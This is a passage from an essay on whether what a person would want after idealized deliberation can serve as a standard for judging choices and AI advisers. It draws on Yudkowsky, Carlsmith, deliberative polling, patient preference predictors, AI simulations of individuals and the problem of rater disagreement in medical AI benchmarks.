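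One response is to pick a single procedure. If Ana's doctors decide that patients should always read the memoir first, the standard gives a single answer, but whoever sets the order has in effect chosen the treatment. Tossing a coin to set the order would be impartial, but the result of the toss would then determine whether Ana's actual choice counts as a mistake.

Another response is to accept only the conclusions that all the acceptable procedures share. Ana might reject refusing all treatment to save her family money, whichever order she reads in. The standard could then mark that choice as a mistake and give no answer about the two treatments. This resembles Yudkowsky's instruction to leave options open where the extrapolation diverges. However, adding procedures to P can only shrink the set of shared conclusions. A single eccentric procedure, such as three months in a community that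 distrusts medicine, could leave no shared conclusions. Requiring 90% agreement instead of unanimity would help, but someone would have to decide how to count procedures, such as whether fifty orderings of the same books count as fifty procedures or one.

Ana's present self could also choose the reading order. She may trust nurses more than memoirists, or want to alternate chapters from the books. But Murray's dilemma returns if she knows which treatment she would prefer after each order, because she can then pick the order that leads to the treatment she already prefers.

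Yudkowsky faced a similar problem when he considered letting someone inspect the predicted outcome before switching the system on. He pointed out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. Letting present-day people veto the outcome would protect them if the process went wrong, but it could also block moral progress.

The best response depends on who is applying the standard. An evaluator scoring Ana's AI adviser should use only the verdicts that all acceptable procedures share, because any other rule would penalize the adviser for an outcome that an acceptable procedure would have approved. Ana has to take one treatment or the other, so she needs an answer even when the procedures disagree. In that case, her own choice of procedure should take priority over her doctors' choice or a coin toss.

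### Whether any procedure is privileged

All three responses assume that someone can say which procedures are acceptable. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up this problem while reconsidering a view he had been inclined to hold, that a person should value whatever an idealized version of that person would value. On this view, the procedure determines what the person should value, as the watch in Enoch's example determines the time, so nobody can defend it by its accuracy. The defence would have to rest on the facts, the person's present attitudes or the person's improved attitudes, and Carlsmith finds problems with each.

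Knowing every fact about the world would not show Ana how to settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake, or how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition. Full information looks like a neutral standard, but also requiring her to be calm or sympathetic would already express a value judgment. A being that knew all the facts might also be too strange to speak for her. Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself, with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to build vast arrays of tiny light-reflecting machines instead of a world of happy puppies. This version can't explain why in terms the actual Carlsmith would understand.

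Relying on Ana's present attitudes avoids that strangeness, but she may be as torn about how to deliberate as she is about the treatments. Even if she isn't, it is unclear why her preferences about how to deliberate should override her others. If she learned that a method of deliberation she approves of would leave her indifferent to her grandchildren, she could reasonably take this as evidence against the method.

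Asking what procedure an improved Ana would choose is circular, because someone must first decide how to improve her. Requiring her to approve of the procedure afterward would not help much, because victims of effective brainwashing would approve too. Carlsmith also finds no natural point at which the deliberation should end. If ten copies of a person thought for a thousand years, a hundred copies could think for longer and check their work.

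This is a strong argument against the idea that one ideal procedure determines what is good for Ana. It is weaker against someone who believes that the truth about what is good for her doesn't depend on any procedure, because that person could rank procedures by how reliably they lead to that truth. They would then have to explain how they know which procedures are more reliable.

Carlsmith thinks much of this standard survives even if his possible idealized selves never converge. He expects hardly any of them to want to spend his resources on eating bricks, so doing that really would be a mistake for him. Where they disagree, he can still treat them as advisers and decide how far to trust each one. He thinks some of these decisions create a person's values instead of discovering them. When a friend was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain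 of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend was free to reject that self. Ana could likewise listen to the versions of herself at the end of both reading orders and then make up her mind, and an evaluator would have no further fact to score her against.

### Disagreement that outlasts deliberation

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, argue against the collective form of the idea, coherent extrapolated volition. They say it implies that people disagree about morality only because they misunderstand each other, have had too little time to think, or act on impulses that their best selves would reject. They argue that some disagreements are fundamental, and they think a society stays together through norms and institutions for managing conflict, such as courts and legislatures, rather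 than through a hidden goal that everyone shares.

They add that communities differ in which arguments they accept. Many refuse to base a present decision on a long chain of hypothetical steps, partly because such chains make it easier for people to reason towards what they already want. Two communities could therefore deliberate carefully for centuries, each by its own standards, without coming any closer to agreement. If this is right, more time to think would not resolve the disagreement, because the communities also disagree about what counts as thinking well.

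The best reply, from Yudkowsky's own text, is that he doesn't assume everyone will agree. The system would act only if there were agreement, and if people's extrapolated wishes are too chaotic, he wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely. He thought it quite unlikely that there was a single unifying moral theory for everyone to find.

Leibo and colleagues also rely on Yudkowsky's story about al-Qaeda programmers who are building a powerful AI system and ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist in their position. They take the story to show that the two sides discover a shared volition. In the original, the two sides agree only on a procedure. The programmers still expect it to lead everyone to Islam, and Yudkowsky evidently does not.

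This reply answers the charge that the proposal assumes hidden harmony, but part of the objection remains. The programmers in the story accept the procedure because they reason about fairness much as Yudkowsky does, and real opponents may not. People also disagree about rules for settling conflicts, such as one that lets a strong wish of 10% of humanity outweigh a weak wish of 60%. If deep disagreements persist, the extrapolation will give little guidance on the questions where people most want it, and the institutions that Leibo and colleagues describe will have to deal with those disagreements.

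Ana is choosing only for herself, so a permanent disagreement with her sister about the sanctity of life isn't necessarily a problem for the standard. Such disagreement matters more if Ana deliberates with other people. She could spend months in thoughtful, honest discussion with either her sister's congregation or hospice nurses, and the two groups could teach her different ideas of what counts as a good reason. Which treatment she chooses could then depend on which group she joined, even if neither group ever persuaded the other.

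### Correcting a person and replacing her values

Deliberation corrects Ana's choice when it leads her to an option that better serves something she already cares about. Suppose she wants to be well enough to play with her grandchildren. If she learns that the fatigue lifts between cycles of treatment, she may switch to the stronger treatment without changing her priorities. Deliberation replaces her values when what she cared about no longer matters to her. Suppose she spends a year with people who believe that suffering purifies the soul, and comes to welcome the nausea. She may be just as sincere and content with her choice, but the treatment now serves an aim she didn't have before.

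Many changes fall in between. If Ana has always wished she were braver, and months of reflection make her braver, her fear of the stronger treatment may fade. She would have lost a motive, but through a change she already wanted, as Fred would if he lost his hatred of Steve. If she had never wanted to be braver, the same change would be harder to call a correction.

It might help to ask whether the persuasion would have worked for any message. A speaker who could have convinced Ana of anything has probably not given her a reason. Carlsmith discusses this test and finds it incomplete. People who love their home town would have loved a different town if they had grown up there, and few regard that love as a distortion. Other influences do depend on their content but are still hard to judge. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An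 altruist would call it brainwashing before reading it and an insight afterwards.

Small steps don't guarantee that a change is only a correction. If each delegate in a chain kept 99% of what the previous one cared about, every delegate could reasonably trust the next, but only about 37% of Ana's original concerns would remain after 100 steps. Delegates therefore need to be compared with the chain's starting point as well as with their neighbours.

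Yudkowsky's measure of distance offers such a comparison. He would much more readily let a distant future self warn people against something than command something they can't understand. This caution suits choices with many options, where people can avoid one and still choose among the rest. Ana has only two treatments, so warning her against one amounts to telling her to take the other.

He set a stricter limit for one human helping another, advising against extrapolating a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his decision. By this rule, Ana's sister could tell her that the fatigue lifts between cycles and ask her to think again, but could not book the stronger treatment on the grounds that Ana would want it after another ten years of thought.

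## Estimating where deliberation would lead

An evaluator might want to use what Ana would want after another ten years of thought as a reference standard. The evaluator can't wait that long, so she has to estimate the result from something observable now. She could watch real people deliberate for a shorter time, ask someone who knows Ana well, or predict Ana's verdict from data.

### Philosophers and the order of questions

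Professional philosophers have often spent years on the same moral puzzles, so their answers should show what long reflection can do. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one, someone diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the other, someone stops it by pushing a hiker into its path or by dropping a person through a trapdoor. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

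People who read the side-track case first rated it 3.2 on average, while those who read it second rated it 4.2. The order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between pushing and diverting. When the side-track case came first, 24% gave the two acts the same rating, compared with 45% when it came second. The order affected philosophers about as much as other academics, and its effect was not detectably smaller among philosophers who specialised in ethics or among those who said they already had a stable opinion.

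Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case. Reflection changed their verdicts, since 39% rated the two acts the same, compared with 54% of the others. But the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. A change of mind after reflection is therefore weak evidence that someone is approaching a settled view.

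The wording mattered even more. Participants also chose how to respond to a disaster, such as a disease that threatens 800 lives, either by saving 200 people for certain or by taking a one in four chance of saving everyone. 79% of philosophers took the gamble when the options stated how many would die, but only 32% did when they stated how many would be saved. David Mandel has suggested that this could be reasonable if readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second scenario participants saw as in the first, but answers to the second were closer to an even split.

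A minute and a half is far from extended deliberation, but 77% of the philosophers already knew the trolley problem, and many had presumably thought about it for much longer before the experiment. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed the order effects. A philosopher who worked through the cases in both orders and noticed that her answers conflicted might still settle on one view. Schwitzgebel and Cushman would not expect the order to change leading specialists' ratings, though they found no level of expertise that prevented the effect.

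### Deliberative polls

Deliberative polling gives people days instead of minutes to consider a question, along with better information and other people to argue with. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) credits the format to the political scientist James Fishkin. The organisers recruit a random sample of the public, ask for their opinions in an anonymous questionnaire, and send them balanced briefing materials. They then randomly assign participants to small groups, which alternate between discussion among themselves and questioning a panel of experts. Participants don't have to reach agreement, and at the end they each fill in the questionnaire again.

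Researchers who study these polls assume that each participant has a "full-consideration attitude", the one she would hold with unlimited information and thought. If A is her present attitude to a policy and A* is her full-consideration attitude, both on a scale from 0 to 1, her present attitude is appropriate to the degree 1 − |A − A*|. Someone at 0.5 whose full-consideration attitude is 0.8 scores 0.7, and moving to 0.6 would raise her score to 0.8.

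Since nobody can observe A*, the researchers looked for signs that social pressure, rather than arguments, had changed people's views. Social pressure should make the views of a group's members more alike, move them further towards the side they started on, or lead members to adopt the views of the group's men and its richer and better-educated members. The researchers pooled 21 polls from Britain, the United States, the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria, in which 5,736 participants in 372 small groups discussed 139 issues.

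These effects were weak or absent, even though the average participant's answer moved by 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1. Counting each group's view of each issue as one case, groups moved further towards their original side in 45% of cases, and the average movement was slightly towards the middle. Members became more alike in about 60% of cases, but usually only a little. Groups moved towards the views of their more advantaged members slightly less than half of the time.

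If groups usually amplified their starting opinion, two groups that began just on either side of the midpoint would end up far apart. The polls are good evidence against that kind of path dependence, but weaker evidence that separate groups move the same way. Suppose two groups discuss one policy and both start at 0.6, slightly in favour. If one ends at 0.45 and the other at 0.75, the average shift is zero, even though the groups now disagree.

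The groups must have moved partly in the same direction, because the average opinion of a whole poll shifted by about 0.09 per issue, and random changes would mostly have cancelled out. But everyone in a poll had the same briefing materials and heard the same experts, and different materials might have moved everyone another way. To measure the effect of the groups themselves, researchers could shuffle the final answers into random groups many times and check whether the real groups differ more from each other than the shuffled ones do. If so, Ana's final opinions would depend partly on which group she joined.

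Averages can also hide changes in who agrees with whom. *Beyond Polarization* links opinion change after deliberation to people accepting some well-reasoned arguments and not others, which can rearrange opinions in ways that standard measures of polarization may miss. Some other kinds of deliberation ask groups for a consensus or a show of hands, and these produce strong conformity. Organisers therefore influence participants' final opinions through their choice of format, even if they have no opinion on the policy themselves.

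### Asking people who know the patient

When patients are too ill to decide for themselves, doctors usually ask a relative or someone the patient has named. Under the principle of substituted judgment, this surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies that tested whether surrogates can do this. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations near the end of life, and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 151 situations, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate if the patient had chosen them or had discussed the patient's wishes with them beforehand.

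*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* concludes that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. That is too harsh if the choice is between accepting and refusing a treatment. Guessing would be wrong half the time, while surrogates are wrong about a third of the time, so they seem to know something about the patient.

Ana's sister might be better at judging how Ana changes her mind than at predicting Ana's current answer. She may have noticed that Ana's first reaction to bad news rarely lasts, or that Ana always regrets decisions she makes to please her children. The studies in the review can't detect this kind of knowledge, because they count a prediction as correct only if it matches what the patient says at the time.

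### Predicting a patient's choice from data

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed replacing or supporting the surrogate's guess with a statistical model, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work. Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, attitudes and experiences, and about the treatments they would want in various situations. For an unconscious patient, the model would then estimate what someone with similar characteristics would most likely want. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* explains that such an estimate matters most when no option is medically superior and the choice depends on how the patient weighs the risks and benefits, as it does for Ana.

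*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports a first working patient preference predictor, built with survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The researchers trained three models to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in hospital records, and the third used more information about the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best model's accuracy was 70.6%.

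A result like this also needs to be compared with the accuracy of a program that gives the same answer for every patient. If 69% of people want resuscitation, a program that always answers "yes" is right 69% of the time. A model can therefore be more accurate than partners without having learned much about individuals. It could still be useful to a hospital, since a partner's guess may be the only alternative, but it would be poor evidence about a patient with unusual priorities. The idea of such a predictor dates to 2007, before Rid and Wendler's formal proposal, but according to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, no hospital or clinic had adopted one 18 years later.

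Critics also object that the original predictor, even if it guessed correctly, would rely on other people's preferences rather than the patient's own values or reasons. Other researchers have therefore proposed a Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, which would be a language model trained on the patient's own writing and other digital records.

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that this proposal faces a dilemma. If Ana's emails show what she would want, her family and doctors can read them directly, with more context than a model would preserve. If they don't, the model can only give a plausible answer based, at best, on what similar people want. The dilemma is strongest when the records either discuss the treatment or contain nothing relevant, but many records fall in between. Years of messages might show how Ana coped with a broken hip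 and what she admired in a dying friend, and a model might combine such clues better than a tired relative reading them overnight.

### AI simulations of individual people

The best evidence on whether language models can combine such clues comes from survey questions rather than medical ones. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then completed several questionnaires, played games for real money, and answered the same questions again two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model different amounts of this information about each person, withheld the answers it had to predict, and told it to imitate that person.

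These are the results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances:

| Source of the prediction | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic data | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
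| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using demographic data to predict people's answers was barely better than giving everyone the most common answer, but using interviews helped considerably. Interviewees directly stated the answer to only about one question in ten, but the interviews gave the model a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. This is some reason to doubt Marchegiani's claim that a model is useless without direct evidence. The simulation that used both sources also matched the real person's answers more often than it matched a prediction based on that person's demographic group.

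The simulations did much worse at predicting what people did with money. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, the simulation with the most information was off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour when something is at stake. A patient's decision about treatment also has stakes, so accuracy on attitude surveys may not carry over to it.

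### Comparing accuracy with people's own consistency

People do not always give the same answer twice, so a program that correctly predicts 72 answers out of 100 may be more accurate than it looks. Suppose 100 people answer a question and 80 of them give the same answer two weeks later. A program that matched 72 of the first answers would score 72/80, or 90% of the people's own consistency. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that a well-known figure of 85% for AI simulations of 1,052 people is a ratio of this kind, not the share of answers the simulations got right.

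This ratio can make a program look better than it is. By the same calculation, predicting the most common answer for everyone in Park's study would score 59.3/79.5, or 75%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that simple guess and people's own consistency a program closes. The simulation with the most information closed about two thirds of the gap, and the one with demographic data closed about a twentieth.

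A program can predict a person's answers more accurately than she repeats them, so people's own consistency is not a strict upper limit either. Suppose she has a stable leaning toward one of two answers and gives that answer nine times out of ten. Two of her answers will agree 82% of the time, because both fit her leaning (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or neither does (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). A program that always predicted the answer she leans toward would be right 90% of the time. A single answer is a less reliable guide because it sometimes departs from her leaning, just as one wine tasting is less reliable than an average over many.

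How consistent people's medical choices are depends on who the patients are and how often researchers ask. In *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time*, Skolarus, Lin and colleagues compared older Americans' answers in 2012 and 2018 about whether they would accept life-prolonging treatment at the end of a serious illness. 86% gave the same answer both times when they imagined severe disability, and 76% did when they imagined severe pain. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 86% of 85 older people in Spain kept their preferences over 18 months. The surrogates' 68% looks somewhat better compared with these figures than with 100%, although the figures come from different people and questions.

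People who are already seriously ill seem to change their minds more. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. The review counted any patient who changed at least once, so patients who were asked more often had more chances to be counted. If a patient has a 15% chance of changing her answer each time she is asked again, she has a 62% chance of changing it at least once in six repeats. This makes the high figures less surprising, but a doctor who relies on last year's form could still be following a preference the patient no longer has.

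Some of the changes had causes that idealized deliberation is supposed to remove. In several studies, patients were more likely to change their preferences if they misunderstood their prognosis or were in distress. A stable preference can also rest on a mistake that nobody has corrected. Consistency therefore indicates how well a program could at best predict someone's answers, but not whether those answers should be the standard.

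### What a perfect prediction would establish

Researchers check surrogates, preference predictors and simulations against what people say now or a few weeks later. Even a perfect score would not show that a method can predict what those people would say after extended deliberation, because a method that accurately reproduces someone's present answers also reproduces her misunderstandings.

In the Toronto angina trial, the decision aid lowered the share of patients who preferred surgery by 17 percentage points. If the aid had that effect on 100 patients, at least 17 would change their minds, so a program that correctly predicted all 100 original answers would be wrong about at least 17 of the informed ones. A relative who foresaw those 17 changes would be a better guide to the patients' informed choices but would score worse on the usual test, which compares predictions with the original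 answers.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* makes a related distinction between what a patient now prefers for a future illness and what she will prefer once she has it. Her preference may also depend on how she deliberates about the illness. Preparing a predictor might itself prompt such deliberation. A patient who spent two hours telling an interviewer about her life might revise a preference along the way. The predictor would then have to represent either her original preference or the one the interview helped produce.

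Researchers could test predictions of deliberation more directly by interviewing people before a deliberative poll, having a program predict each person's final answers, and comparing its accuracy with that of assuming nobody will change. If 70% of answers stay the same, a program that is right 70% of the time has shown no ability to predict the effect of deliberation. It would have to identify who changes and in which direction. Researchers could then repeat the test with different briefing materials to see whether the program is predicting the participants' own reasoning or just the influence of one set of documents. But even a program that passed would have predicted the result of only a few days' discussion, and Ana's evaluator needs predictions for months or years of it.

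### Whether values are regular enough to extrapolate

To go beyond what anyone has tested, a program would have to extend Ana's values to questions and experiences that are new to her. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz gives a reason to doubt that language models can do this reliably. He starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that all true things are connected in a web. If so, a model can use the truths it has learned to fill gaps in its training data and spot falsehoods that don't fit.

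Queloz calls truths systematic if they are consistent and one can infer some of them from others. Suppose a three-by-three grid contains a single x, which is not in the top row, the bottom row, or the right-hand square of the middle row. Anyone who knows this can work out that the x is not in the right-hand column.

Truths about value may not fit together in this way. Value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams hold that there are many distinct values, that they conflict even within one person, and that no common unit measures them all. Ana may put honesty above kindness with her doctor and do the reverse with her grandchildren, and have good reasons both times. Queloz argues that the less systematic values are, the harder it is for a model to extend them to new cases, and the more people have to decide for themselves. He does not think such decisions are arbitrary, because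 people can have good reasons to put one value first in a particular situation without a general rule for weighing the two.

Value monists disagree, because they think everything valuable is valuable for the same underlying reason. Queloz cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who favours a utilitarianism based on satisfying preferences, and the psychologist Joshua Greene, who wants a common currency for weighing values. If monists are right, a model could in principle work out the best trade-off in a new case. But this won't help estimate Ana's own verdict unless she would accept such a theory after deliberating.

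A better reply is that predicting a person doesn't require her values to be systematic. Ana's conclusion after a given course of deliberation would be a fact about her psychology, and people often predict what their inconsistent friends will do. Prediction requires only some regularity in how she responds to arguments and experiences. Park's simulations predicted many attitudes from a two-hour interview, though no one had first shown that those attitudes were consistent. This reply works only where something about Ana determines what she would conclude. If she could reasonably end up with either treatment, a confident prediction would hide that fact.

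The simulations also made people look more systematic than they were. The average strength of the correlation between two survey answers was 0.12 among the real participants, but 0.21 in the simulation with the most information and 0.36 in the one that used only demographic data. The simulated people's opinions also followed their political ideology more closely. Greater consistency alone doesn't show that a simulation is closer to a person's considered preferences, even if reflection would make the person more consistent too. There is usually more than one way to make conflicting beliefs consistent, and the simulation may not produce the one the person would have chosen.

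## How disagreement among judges limits the standard

People sometimes give different answers to the same question, and panel members also disagree with each other. Four of Ana's five oncologists recommended the stronger treatment and one did not. Before using that vote as a reference standard, an evaluator should know whether five other oncologists would have voted the same way, and whether the dissenter overlooked something or just puts less weight on survival. Inter-rater reliability (how consistently different judges rate the same items) shows how much a verdict depends on who is on the panel, but not why the judges differ.

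### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two judges give the same answer. It is high whenever one answer is much more common than the other. If two doctors each approve 90% of an AI system's responses at random, they will both approve 81% and both reject 1%, and so agree on 82%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. If p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − p<sub>e</sub>). It is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

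Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical AI systems. Physicians read AI responses to health questions and marked whether each response met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 77% of the labels were positive and that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Raw agreement was therefore about 77.5%. Chance agreement would be 0.77² + 0.23², or about 0.646, so kappa is (0.775 − 0.646)/(1 − 0.646), or about 0.36.

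The kappa of 0.37 is approximate. A few cases had up to five physicians, and a single dissenter counted as a split. Pairs of physicians disagreed slightly less often, 22.0% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.38. The calculation also assumes that all physicians approve responses equally often, and it pools easy-to-meet criteria with hard ones. Some of the agreement only reflects that difference in difficulty, and removing it would lower kappa to roughly 0.28.

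High raw agreement can also hide the errors that matter most. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of an AI judge that checks 100 medical notes for safety. The judge misses five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms, so it agrees with clinicians on the other 90. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, it has caught 45 of them and kappa is 0.80. If only five are unsafe, it has caught none and kappa is −0.05.

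For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the things rated:

ICC = V<sub>items</sub> / (V<sub>items</sub> + V<sub>judges</sub> + V<sub>rest</sub>)

V<sub>items</sub> is the variance due to differences between the items, and V<sub>judges</sub> is the variance due to some judges being stricter than others. V<sub>rest</sub> covers everything else, including mistakes and one judge's particular reaction to one response. Suppose V<sub>judges</sub> and V<sub>rest</sub> add up to 0.8. If the responses are all of similar quality and V<sub>items</sub> is 0.2, the ICC is 0.2. If the responses range from terrible to excellent and V<sub>items</sub> is 3.2, the same judges have an ICC of 0.8.

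A low ICC can therefore mean that the items being judged differed little. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), five senior specialists rated reports by physicians and 16 AI systems. The ICCs for their average ratings ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, which corresponds to about 0.37 to 0.76 for a single specialist. But these reports varied widely in quality. The best AI systems beat the physicians in almost every case, while one of the worst gave 42 of 60 patients the same diagnosis. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts' ratings of overall quality had an ICC of −0.15, which can happen in a small sample when the items barely differ. The experts' ratings were only 0.67 points apart on average, but the two kinds of AI output differed by just 0.39 points.

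### What averaging can and cannot fix

Averaging several judges' ratings reduces the effect of their individual errors. Let r be the ICC for a single judge, and let the total variance of one judge's ratings be 1. Differences among the items account for r of that variance, and error accounts for the remaining 1 − r. If the judges' errors are independent, averaging k judges leaves the item variance at r and reduces the error variance to (1 − r)/k. The reliability of the average is therefore r/(r + (1 − r)/k), which simplifies to kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

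For r = 0.2, the formula gives:

| Number of judges | Reliability of the average | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The last column is the square root of the reliability, which is the highest correlation even a perfect measure could have with the panel's average, as it was for the wine judges. An AI evaluator whose scores correlate at 0.60 with the average of three such judges is close to the limit of 0.65, and nobody could tell from that panel whether a better evaluator existed.

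The formula treats disagreement among judges as error. Suppose half of a panel gives a response 1 out of 5 because it never mentions that it comes from an AI system, and the other half gives it 5 because it sends the user to a doctor. The average is 3, which is nobody's opinion, and recruiting more judges from both camps only makes that average more stable.

The average can also hide a difference that every judge sees. If the two camps swap their scores on a second response, both responses average 3. They count as equally good under the standard, although every judge scored them four points apart.

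### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Psychiatrists who judge AI systems may fall into camps of this kind. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages, written as if by people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. The responses came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences. Each then scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and potential harm, without knowing which system had written it.

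The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening. The researchers follow the convention that an ICC below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the lowest ICC to 0.223 and the highest to 0.556, as the formula predicts.

Jafari and her co-authors report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. On average, the psychiatrists' scores differed from the three raters' mean by 0.60 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for responses that might punish behaviour related to ADHD. They disagreed about as much over responses that might reinforce hallucinations as over those about suicide. They disagreed more about suicide than about ADHD even though the safety rules for suicide are clearer. That difference was statistically significant, although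 the gaps between topics are small on a five-point scale.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different clinical philosophies. Rater A first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether the response would encourage the person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold response could fail by driving the person away. Rater C paid most attention to the user's culture and circumstances.

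The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this factor, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4. Rater C gave high scores only to responses that reminded users they were talking to an AI system and not a professional. Rater A required only that a response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Jafari and her co-authors conclude that this is a principled disagreement about the role of AI systems, and that an average of the two scores would represent neither psychiatrist's view.

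The interviews are good evidence that the two psychiatrists applied different standards, but the wording of the scale may have made their scores differ more. A score of 2 was for responses that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 was for responses that stated their role clearly and recommended professional care when needed. A response that recommended a doctor without mentioning that it came from an AI system fitted neither description. If the researchers had scored disclaimers and referrals separately, the psychiatrists might have agreed about what each response contained and differed only on how much a disclaimer matters.

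The researchers also report a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 for boundaries. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to disagreement expected by chance. They take the negative value to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. But alpha can also be negative when one rater is consistently stricter than another. If Rater A gave every response a 4 and Rater C gave every response a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither rated any response above another.

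Rater C's harm scores fit the account of a consistent philosophy less well. They averaged more than 4.7, the highest of the three raters' scores, and Jafari and her co-authors take them to mean that Rater C saw the most danger. But 5 on their scale means no foreseeable harm, so Rater C either found the responses the least harmful or read the scale backwards.

With only three raters, the study can't show how common each philosophy is among psychiatrists. The researchers present the study as proof that such disagreement exists and say other panels need to replicate it.

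### What divided physicians in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas studied far more judges. They analysed 60,896 HealthBench judgments by 186 physicians, covering 34 criteria. Each of the 29,511 cases paired a response with a criterion, and 94% of the cases were judged by exactly two physicians.

An estimated 2.4% of the variation in the labels came from which physician was judging and 15.8% from which criterion applied. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Differences in strictness between physicians therefore mattered little, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

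Borgohain and Mariathas describe the 81.8% as a mixture of two kinds of noise, but it also includes real differences between responses, because their model has no separate term for the case. If two physicians agree that one response meets a criterion and that another fails it, that difference counts towards the 81.8% even though the physicians don't disagree.

Their other figures allow a rough correction. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs disagree, or 0.11 here, so disagreement accounts for about 61% of the total variance of about 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for strictness leaves roughly 58 percentage points of case-specific disagreement, which is still the largest component. The other 23 or so points of the 81.8 come from differences between responses on which the physicians agreed.

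The medical specialty, the length of the response and a numerical representation of the text's meaning did little to predict which cases would divide the physician judges. Missing information was a better predictor. In a separate exercise, physicians had classified some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The judges split on 28.0% of cases when the uncertainty came from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty.

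Surprisingly, genuine medical ambiguity made no difference, perhaps because the judges did not have to settle the medical question. Two doctors who don't know whether a drug works can still agree that a response admitted the uncertainty. The effect of missing context may come partly from the criteria. Physicians disagreed most, in 30% of cases, on criteria about seeking more context, and those criteria probably applied most often to questions that lacked it.

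### Differences between people and differences between cases

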